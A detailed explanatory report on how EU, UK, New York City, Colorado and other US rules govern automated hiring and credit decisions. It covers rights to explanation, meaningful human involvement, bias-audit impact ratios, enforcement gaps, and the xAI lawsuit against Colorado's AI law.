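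Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would endanger a company's business secrets. The CJEU held that a country cannot use such a rule to decide cases in advance. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation and decides how much that person can see.

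A company can therefore no longer decide for itself what to withhold as a trade secret, but someone still has to bring a case. CK had already won a final judgment and needed further proceedings to find out what it entitled her to, which few people would do over a €10 phone contract.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Even before the GDPR took effect, legal scholars were arguing about whether it contained a right to explanation. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the new law would in effect create one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not. They accepted that a company must describe in general how its system works, which it can do before deciding about anyone, but denied that it must explain afterwards why the system had rejected a particular person.

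The argument that the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of individual decisions had good textual support. The safeguards listed in Article 22 include human intervention and the chance to contest a decision, but not explanation. A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in a recital, and recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own. The European Parliament had proposed putting an explanation into the binding text, but the final version left it out. Article 15(1)(h) also uses the same words as the articles on what a company must tell people when it collects their data, and at that point there is usually no decision to explain.

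Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in 2017 that information is "meaningful" only if it helps a person exercise their rights, for example by contesting a decision. A person can make an Article 15 request after the decision, so the timing does not rule out an explanation of the result. Selbst and Powles also argued that the two kinds of explanation are often hard to separate. If a company explains how its system weighs experience and tells the supervisor what experience it recorded for her, she can work out much of why it rejected her.

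The 2025 judgment mostly supported Selbst and Powles's position. The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result, largely because they need one to challenge a decision. But the court based this right on Article 15, so Wachter and colleagues are still correct that the safeguards in Article 22 do not mention explanation. The court's suggestion about different data also resembles an earlier proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell that companies tell people what would have had to be different for them to succeed.

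The judgment is less helpful when a company does not understand its own system. The explanation must describe what the system "actually applied", but a simple account of a large machine-learning model may be an approximation. The court gave no test for how accurate a simplification must be. A company could truthfully tell an applicant that two more years' experience would have changed the result, without mentioning that removing an employment gap would have changed it too.

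### When human involvement counts

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, it would not protect applicants if a recruiter merely clicked "confirm" on each rejection. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes the word "solely" as a long-standing concern.

EU regulators treat a decision as solely automated, even if a person is involved, when that person routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result. Under their guidelines from 2017 and 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. When the company assesses the risks of the processing, it should also record how much human involvement there is and at what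 stage.

A recruiter who confirmed 460 rejections in 15 minutes, or about two seconds each, would fail this test. A more careful recruiter would also fail it if they could see only the scores or needed a manager's permission to reinstate anyone.

Courts have also looked for evidence of human involvement. In a Dutch case, drivers challenged Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts for suspected fraud. A district court in Amsterdam accepted in 2021 that Uber's staff had been sufficiently involved. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, because Uber had not shown that its staff's part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. Uber had named a team and described a procedure, so documenting a human role is probably not enough on its own. The courts' disagreement suggests that it is still uncertain how much human involvement is sufficient.

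The SCHUFA judgment supports the stricter approach. The banks had staff who could in theory have ignored a low score, but the CJEU looked at how strongly the banks relied on it in practice. The court did not rule on what an individual reviewer must do, and no EU rule sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of decisions that reviewers must reverse. A low reversal rate proves little by itself, because reviewers may agree with the software when it is right.

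A recruiter who spends three minutes on each CV, sees the software's score and agrees with it 455 times out of 460 is probably meaningfully involved in the decisions, even if the score influenced her more than she realised. Rejected applicants would then have no right under Article 22 to have the decision reviewed, and the company could argue that it didn't have to explain the software's logic either. Article 86 of the AI Act would cover them, once it can be used, because it extends to decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk system's output. Until then, human involvement can leave applicants with weaker legal rights, whether or not it helped them.

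### The UK's looser rule

The UK had the same Article 22 until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a law firm's table of start dates, lists these new rules on automated decisions as in force from 5 February 2026.

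For most personal data, UK law now allows organisations to let software make significant decisions. They no longer have to show that this is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. They still need a lawful ground for using the data, and they cannot use the new ground of "recognised legitimate interests", which covers a short list of purposes such as preventing crime. Restrictions like the old ones still apply to decisions based even partly on special category data.

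| | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards |
| Special category data | Stricter exceptions | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
| Human intervention | On request | On request |
| Chance to respond and contest | Yes | Yes |
| Definition of "solely automated" | Left to regulators and courts | No "meaningful human involvement" |

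A British warehouse company could therefore use software to reject 460 applicants without proving that its recruiters were too busy to read their CVs. Littler, an employment law firm, considers automated decisions "significantly easier" for employers in the UK than in the EU. The stricter rule would still apply if the software took special category data into account, such as an applicant's explanation that a two-year gap in their CV was for cancer treatment.

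The UK rules still give people a right to a human. *Article 22C*, in Mishcon de Reya's unofficial version of the UK law, requires the organisation to give people information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This list is slightly longer than the minimum safeguards in the EU's Article 22, which do not include the duty to give information about the decision. UK law also keeps the right to meaningful information about the logic involved, although British courts can choose whether to follow the CJEU's 2025 interpretation of it.

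The UK law is also clearer about token reviewers. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. This puts the regulators' approach into statute but doesn't define "meaningful". With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that specify when human involvement counts as meaningful, and they could use these to require proper reviews or to approve fairly weak ones.

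### The proposal to change Article 22

The EU is considering amending the GDPR through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025. This is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already in force.

The Commission wanted to reword Article 22 as a statement of when automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected to this move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change might not matter much by itself, because the same three exceptions would remain. A recital in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) would matter more, because under it an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could also have taken it. The warehouse company could then argue that the 50 hours its recruiters would need to read the CVs were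 irrelevant.

National governments seemed unconvinced at first. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to Article 22 appeared to have been dropped from the first compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, but that text was only a working draft. Ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The European Parliament still had more than 1,000 amendments to consider at that point and had not agreed its own position. Talks on a final text cannot start until it does. On 17 November Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, still described the GDPR changes as planned. The original Article 22 therefore remains in force in the EU, and the warehouse company cannot rely on the Commission's more generous version.

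## Which laws require a bias audit, and what does one measure?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. Few other laws require as much. Colorado makes insurers check their own systems for unfair discrimination, while California and Illinois prohibit discriminatory hiring software without requiring anyone to test it. Researchers studying the New York law found that few of the employers they checked had published an audit. The city did little to enforce the law in its first two years.

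### Which hiring tools need an audit

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) requires bias audits of what it calls automated employment decision tools. These use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and they "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The law covers only screening, so software that sets pay or chooses whom to dismiss doesn't need an audit.

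Most disputes about the law's scope turn on the words "substantially assist". Under the final rule of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a tool meets that test only if the employer:

- relies on its output alone;
- gives its output more weight than any other single criterion;
- or lets its output overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

If the warehouse company were in New York City, its automatic rejections would clearly require a bias audit, because nobody reads the CVs. If a recruiter instead weighed the software's score alongside experience and an interview, the requirement would depend on the weights. The company would need an audit if the score counted for 40 per cent and the other two for 30 per cent each, but not if all three counted equally. An outsider cannot check which weights the recruiter used.

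The rule also applies only if a computer at least partly chose the inputs and their weights. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) points out that this exempts a formula whose weights a manager set by hand, even if the manager set them to discriminate. The rule defines a "candidate" as someone who has applied for a specific job, so software that searches online profiles for people to approach appears to be exempt too.

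### The audit, the summary and the notice

The software vendor can arrange the yearly audit and several employers can share it, but each employer is responsible for having one. According to Groves and colleagues, the city put the duty on employers mainly because most vendors are probably outside its jurisdiction.

The auditor must not have used, developed or distributed the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. This excludes the vendor's own data scientists, but the company being audited still chooses and pays the auditor.

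Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, and each group's number of applicants, rates and ratios. It must also include the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer has to keep the summary online for six months after last using the tool, but does not have to send it to the city.

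Employers must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that a tool will assess them and which qualifications and characteristics it will consider. A statement on the employer's careers page is enough. The notice must also explain how to ask for another selection process or a disability accommodation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls this a right to "opt out", but this overstates the right, because the city's rule states that it does not require an employer to provide an alternative process.

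The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day for 365 days). It adds that the law doesn't say whether violations are counted per system, per applicant or per job posting. If the warehouse company's first offence was failing to notify 1,000 city residents on one day, its maximum fine could be $500 or $500,000, depending on how violations are counted.

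Local Law 144 does not let applicants sue over a missing audit, but it preserves any rights they have under other laws, such as anti-discrimination laws.

### How to calculate the ratio

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into groups, the auditor makes two calculations:

*selection rate = number selected ÷ number who applied*

*impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group*

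Suppose a tool advances 80 of 200 applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in another.

| | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Second group | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75 |

Members of the second group were three-quarters as likely to advance as members of the first. The auditor makes this comparison separately for men and women, for each racial and ethnic category, and for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Asian women.

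Some tools only score applicants, and the employer decides how to use the scores. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of the group that scored above the median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by that of the highest-scoring group.

The city's example of a scoring tool shows why the combinations matter. Women have a ratio of 0.82 compared with men, but Asian women have a ratio of only 0.33 compared with the highest-scoring combinations. However, the 0.33 ratio is based on very small groups, with 12 Asian women and only four people in one of the top groups.

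US employers usually judge such ratios by the four-fifths rule. Under federal guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it to. The ratio of 0.75 in the table is below this threshold, but it would have been exactly 0.80 if the tool had advanced 32 people from the second group instead of 30.

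The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. An employer can lose a discrimination case with a ratio above four-fifths, and can still try to justify its selection method if the ratio is lower. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although the published ratio may give rejected applicants useful evidence for a discrimination claim.

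### What the ratio misses

The impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool picks the right people. A tool that advanced the best 40 per cent of the men and a random 40 per cent of the women would have a perfect ratio of 1.00, even though it treated capable women badly.

The audit does not have to cover disability, age or pregnancy. If the warehouse company's software gives applicants lower scores for employment gaps, it may reject many people who were once seriously ill, but the auditor does not have to count them.

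Small groups cause a different problem, because one person can change the ratio a lot. If ten people from a group apply and three advance, the selection rate is 30 per cent. One more success would raise it to 40 per cent and, in the example above, move the ratio from 0.75 to 1.00. To limit such swings, the rule lets the auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as long as the summary justifies this and still gives the group's numbers. Among 1,000 applicants, that could be a group of up to 19 people. The exemption makes statistical sense, but auditors may never report a ratio for some of the smallest minorities.

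The required calculation can also hide a gap among the highest scorers, because it counts only whether people score above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The scoring rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 16 of them are men, 16 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women are selected, a ratio of 0.25.

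Pooling data from several employers can have a similar effect. The rule normally requires historical data (data from real use of the tool), but an employer may use other companies' data if it contributes its own or has never used the tool. The warehouse company advanced 60 per cent of its 600 men and 45 per cent of its 400 women, a ratio of 0.75. If the auditor adds data on 9,000 people who applied to other employers, half of them women, and those employers advanced 60 per cent of both sexes, the pooled rates are 60 per cent for men and about 59 per cent for women. The warehouse company could then publish a ratio of 0.98.

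### What employers published

Wright and colleagues tested compliance about five months after the law took effect. They had 155 students act as job seekers and look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, some may have decided that their tool did not "substantially assist" anyone, and some may have sent their notices by email. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. The study therefore gives a minimum for compliance but doesn't estimate violations. This is also a weakness in the law, because the city has much the same difficulty unless it investigates.

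Employers may also prefer to avoid an audit because a poor ratio could help someone sue them. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish such a result. A lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines, so an employer that expects a bad result has a financial reason to decide that its tool is exempt.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the audits themselves. Over 18 months, the researchers searched for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report, though much of that software may not need an audit. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on the issue, but the team has published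 its data and code for others to check.

Of the 116 audits, 53 per cent had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios instead of audits, and found that 96 per cent of those in a smaller set of reports were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because one audit can include many ratios. If 4 per cent of ratios are low and an audit includes 20, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one will be low, assuming the ratios are independent. Some of the low ratios probably reflect small groups and others may be signs of real problems, so the 53 per cent figure doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate.

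A more serious difficulty is that 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, who can usually decline to give it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. For each group, they assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to it, first that the tool had rejected them all and then that it had selected them all:

*lowest rate = selected ÷ (applied + unknown)*

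*highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)*

In the earlier example, 30 of 100 people in the second group advanced. With 25 unknown applicants, the group's true rate could be from 24 per cent (30 ÷ 125) to 44 per cent (55 ÷ 125). Dividing those rates by the first group's 40 per cent gives ratios from 0.60 to 1.10, so the second group might have done much worse than the published ratio of 0.75 suggests, or slightly better than the first group.

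On these assumptions, 70 per cent of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the unknown applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest, the figure fell to 28 per cent. The audits contain too little information to choose between these assumptions.

More than half of the audits had a ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most-selected group. In 16 per cent of the reports, the auditor used test data instead of data from real applicants, and at least one generated the scores with a random-number function. Several companies' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to share the same results. The rules may well allow this, but readers could not tell how much of the data came from the company that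 posted the report.

It was also hard to see whether a tool had improved. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some employers or auditors had erased the earlier report by posting the new one at the same web address.

To learn from auditors what had gone wrong, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023 and analysed 46 public comments on the draft rules. Auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The researchers also argue that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Some auditors declined to take part, and some of the researchers had submitted comments on the draft rules, so the study is better evidence about auditors' difficulties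 than about how many employers evaded the law.

### How the city has enforced the law

Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a web page from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The page also invites complaints about missing audits, summaries and notices. A system that depends on complaints is a poor fit for this law, because an applicant who never received a notice usually won't know that software was involved.

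In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to send the complaint to the employer it was about. Timko and Schmidt work at DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so would benefit from stricter enforcement.

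The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, none yet proved, including problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and the way companies had posted the results. The companies were included because researchers had already found audits on their websites, so the comparison does not cover companies that published nothing, where the worst violations may be.

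The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints, monitor the yearly deadline and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, to research why complaints were so rare, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than the changes it agreed to, because better handling of complaints helps little if hardly anyone complains.

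The department has since become more assertive. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* said Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws, which would include Local Law 144.

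Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025. Timko and Schmidt say the Comptroller found that such actions were rare and that the department did not check whether companies had fixed the problems. No fine appears to have become public in 2026 either, although the city could have settled cases quietly. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees.

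### Rules that encourage testing without an audit

Colorado's testing requirements come closest to New York City's, but they apply to insurance. A 2021 state law forbids insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Detailed rules took effect for life insurers in November 2023. Insurers must assess their systems for such discrimination, document their testing and report to the state's insurance regulator. Groves and colleagues note that insurers do not need an independent audit.

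California's Civil Rights Council adopted regulations, in effect since October 2025, that apply the state's existing ban on job discrimination to automated systems. They do not require employers to test those systems for bias, but they make such testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence when someone brings a claim. Recent testing would strengthen an employer's defence if the employer fixed the problems it found, but any it ignored would be evidence against it. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported in July that employers in the state faced increasingly complex obligations.

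Illinois House Bill 3773, in force since January 2026, amended the state's Human Rights Act. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), the amendment makes it a civil rights violation to use AI in covered employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory. It also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic, and requires employers to tell employees when they use AI for covered purposes. The state has postponed the rules on what this notice must contain. The law does not require an audit, though an employer that never compares its results across groups may not know it is breaking the law.

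Connecticut considered New York City's approach but did not adopt the audit requirement. Its Senate Bill 5, whose employment rules start in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about their hiring software. As in California, courts may consider anti-bias testing.

| Rule | In force | Who must test for bias? | Independent audit? | Bans discriminatory results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Independent auditor | Yes, yearly | No, but other laws do |
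| Colorado, insurance | November 2023 for life insurers | The insurer | No | Yes |
| California, employment | October 2025 | Nobody, but tests count as evidence | No | Yes |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | January 2026 | Nobody | No | Yes |
| Connecticut, SB5 | October 2027 | Nobody, but tests count as evidence | No | Yes, through existing law |

New York City's law is the only one in the table that requires an independent bias audit. It is also the only one that does not itself link the results to a ban on discrimination. Its audits are meant for the public to read, whereas in the four states a poor result matters mainly because it could help prove a violation.

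### Should the law require audits?

The best argument for mandatory audits is that a rejected applicant cannot audit the system herself. The night-shift supervisor knows she was rejected, but only the company and its vendor have the results for the other 999 applicants. Without an audit, she may never learn enough to suspect discrimination, let alone prove it. That makes a ban like the one in Illinois hard to enforce, because it depends on evidence that the employer has no duty to collect.

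Using independent auditors may also help. Groves and colleagues cite research from other fields that found third-party audits were of higher quality than audits by a company's own staff or its contractors. A duty to publish also gives a vendor a reason to fix its software before the results appear, but nobody has shown that vendors did this in New York. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from the available evidence whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or just made it harder to monitor.

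Opponents can argue that audits may give false reassurance. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening was free of bias, but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. An applicant who reads such claims may be worse informed than one who reads nothing. Audits also cost money, and employers can try different datasets or models until the ratio looks acceptable.

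Much of this evidence counts against the design of New York's law rather than against audits in general. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, that the regulator keep all the reports in one public place, and that auditors measure results at the cut-offs employers actually use. They also want audits to cover more characteristics and to show the uncertainty from missing data. These changes would have exposed the warehouse company's ratio of 0.75, which the current rules let it hide in pooled data. The researchers doubt that their recommendations would be enough, and some of the recommendations would require employers to collect more sensitive information about applicants.

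A required minimum ratio would stop employers from publishing a very low result and carrying on as before, but a strict threshold of 0.8 would often penalise employers for chance results in small groups and could give them even more reason to claim that their tools are exempt. It would make more sense for a low ratio to trigger an investigation in which the employer could justify the tool. The four-fifths rule in federal guidelines already works roughly this way. This approach would require a regulator to read the audits, which New York City's regulator has only recently promised to do properly.

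## What do US state and federal rules require when software decides about people?

Colorado and California will start to regulate automated decisions about people on 1 January 2027. Colorado requires companies to explain a decision that went against someone and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person review it. California requires advance notice and often a way to opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person. No federal statute does the same nationwide, though federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and a White House memorandum sets rules for federal agencies' own AI. The Trump administration wants to override many state AI laws.

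### The Colorado law that never took effect

Colorado's first attempt, Senate Bill 24-205, became law in May 2024. It required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, calls it the country's first comprehensive state AI law. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), employers would have had to introduce measures including risk management programmes, impact assessments, annual reviews and disclosures about discrimination. Rejected applicants would also have received the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

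The act did not require an independent bias audit of the kind New York City requires. But a warehouse company could hardly have claimed to be taking reasonable care if it never compared its results for men and women, so it would have had good reason to look for the gap between 60 and 45 per cent.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition, and several other leading Colorado Democrats had similar concerns, according to News From The States' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the act before it took effect. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. It relies instead on notices and on rights people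 can use after a decision goes against them.

The night-shift supervisor loses little from this change because she has a specific error to correct, but women with employment gaps lose more. Individual explanations will not reveal that the software rejects more women than men. State discrimination law still applies, but SB 26-189 does not require the company to look for such a pattern.

### When software "materially influences" a decision

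SB 26-189 regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. The law applies only when the decision concerns education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services, and the output "materially influences" it. To meet that test, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people.

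The warehouse company's automatic rejections clearly qualify, and the ranked list the recruiter uses to choose whom to call most likely does too. In New York City, a company can avoid the bias audit by giving the software's score the same weight as each of two other criteria. That would not help in Colorado, because a third of the total is not trivial.

It is harder to tell whether software influenced a person who agreed with it. The attorney general's October 2026 draft rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision if it was about the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. The company can rebut this by showing, for example, that someone independently reviewed substantial information, or that the company consistently applied a fixed cut-off. If it rejected everyone without a forklift licence, it could attribute the rejection to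 that rule instead of the score.

Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A recruiter who read every CV and agreed with the software 455 times out of 460 would trigger the presumption 455 times, however independent her judgment was. Crenshaw argued that this weakens the incentive to have people review decisions at all.

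Companies can rebut the presumption, which weakens the objection. Only the company knows how its recruiter reached her decisions, so an applicant who had to prove the software's influence would nearly always fail. A company that cannot rebut the presumption only has to explain and reconsider its decision, which is a modest burden if the decision was sound. Consumer groups have the opposite worry. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, testified in October that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

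The act has many exemptions. It does not cover calculators, spellcheckers, ordinary spreadsheets or tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reader. It also leaves out advertising, search, content moderation and fraud prevention. Insurers subject to the state's 2021 insurance law count as compliant in their insurance business. Hospitals and other organisations covered by federal health privacy law mostly need to give patients only a general notice, although they must explain software that decides who gets financial help with bills. Insurers and hospitals must still follow the act when they hire people. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that small companies and non-profits get no exemption.

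### What a rejected applicant can demand

Before the software influences a decision, the company must tell applicants that it uses ADMT and how to find out more. A prominent notice near the application form is enough.

If the decision goes against the supervisor, the company has 30 days to give her a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. The company must also explain her rights and give her a simple way to ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types, categories and sources of personal data the software used. It only has to pass on the details the developer supplied, and it can withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is withholding something.

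The supervisor might still not learn why she failed. The company could write that software scored her application and that her score was below the cut-off, which would describe the decision and the software's role without mentioning the misread date. But the attorney general's first draft of the rules, from August 2026, required companies to give the principal reasons and did not accept a generic reference to "internal policies", according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. How useful these explanations are therefore depends heavily on the final rules, which must be ready by 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

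The supervisor could next ask for her data, which under the October draft would include her final score or rank. Crenshaw objects that people could use such scores to work out how a company's proprietary model operates, and would prefer to disclose only the categories of data behind them. Seeing a score of 31 would not help the supervisor much, because the act does not let her correct opinions, predictions or scores. It would help her more to see an entry such as "six months' experience", which she could correct if that is wrong, because the act covers factually incorrect or materially inaccurate data.

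A correction does not by itself reopen the decision. To reopen it, she needs "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which Colorado defines in more detail than the UK defines meaningful human involvement. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence and not default to the software's output. Here the primary evidence is her CV, which shows the six years.

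However, the company has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the act does not define that phrase. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) includes factors for deciding when a review meets this test. If 100 of the 460 rejected applicants asked for a review and each one took ten minutes, the company would need about 17 hours, and it would struggle to argue that this was unreasonable. A lender that refuses 50,000 applications a month would have a better argument, although it probably also makes more mistakes. The 2024 act required human review if it was technically feasible, which it nearly always is, but the new test lets companies argue that it would be too expensive.

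### Who enforces the Colorado act

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189. A person who doesn't receive a required explanation cannot sue under the law, but keeps any claim under other laws. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company must get notice and 60 days to fix it. The attorney general can skip this step if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, so a company that deliberately waits for a warning before complying risks losing the 60 days. The right to this period ends in January 2030.

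The attorney general will have few staff to find violations. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York City's experience suggests that a law like this achieves little if the regulator waits for complaints. From January 2028 until the requirement ends in 2030, the attorney general must report how many cases he has brought and how many cure periods he has offered, which should at least show whether he is enforcing the act.

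The department has told companies that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapt. Crenshaw wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations, because the department's statement is not binding and companies may see the final text only weeks before it applies. This complaint is reasonable for the detailed rules but less persuasive for the basic duties, which companies have been able to read in the statute since May.

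### The xAI lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 act. In its complaint, xAI (2026) argued that the act violated the First Amendment by stopping developers from producing speech that Colorado disliked and making them conform to the state's views on controversial subjects.

The US Justice Department joined the case later that month with a different argument. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the department alleged that the act denied people equal protection by compelling and authorising discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and religion. The claim about authorising discrimination had some basis in the text, because the act did not count efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination as algorithmic discrimination.

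Colorado joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause in enforcement of its AI law, and a magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the state could not penalise violations that occurred before the court ruled on xAI's planned injunction request or within 14 days after the ruling. xAI was to make that request, or amend its complaint, within 28 days of Colorado adopting new legislation or rules (HR Dive, 2026). In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the case was continuing and enforcement was still suspended.

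It is unclear whether this pause protects companies from SB 26-189. The judge's order concerned the 2024 act, and the attorney general's office has been preparing to enforce the new one from January. The replacement also removed most of what the lawsuit attacked. A duty to tell an applicant that software rejected her is much harder to portray as censorship than a duty to prevent discriminatory outputs. xAI could still argue that requiring developers to document their systems' risks and limitations compels speech.

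### How California differs

California issued its rules under its consumer privacy law, so they apply only to businesses which that law covers. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business is covered if it meets any one of three thresholds: annual revenue of about $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A small warehouse company might therefore have to comply in Colorado but not in California.

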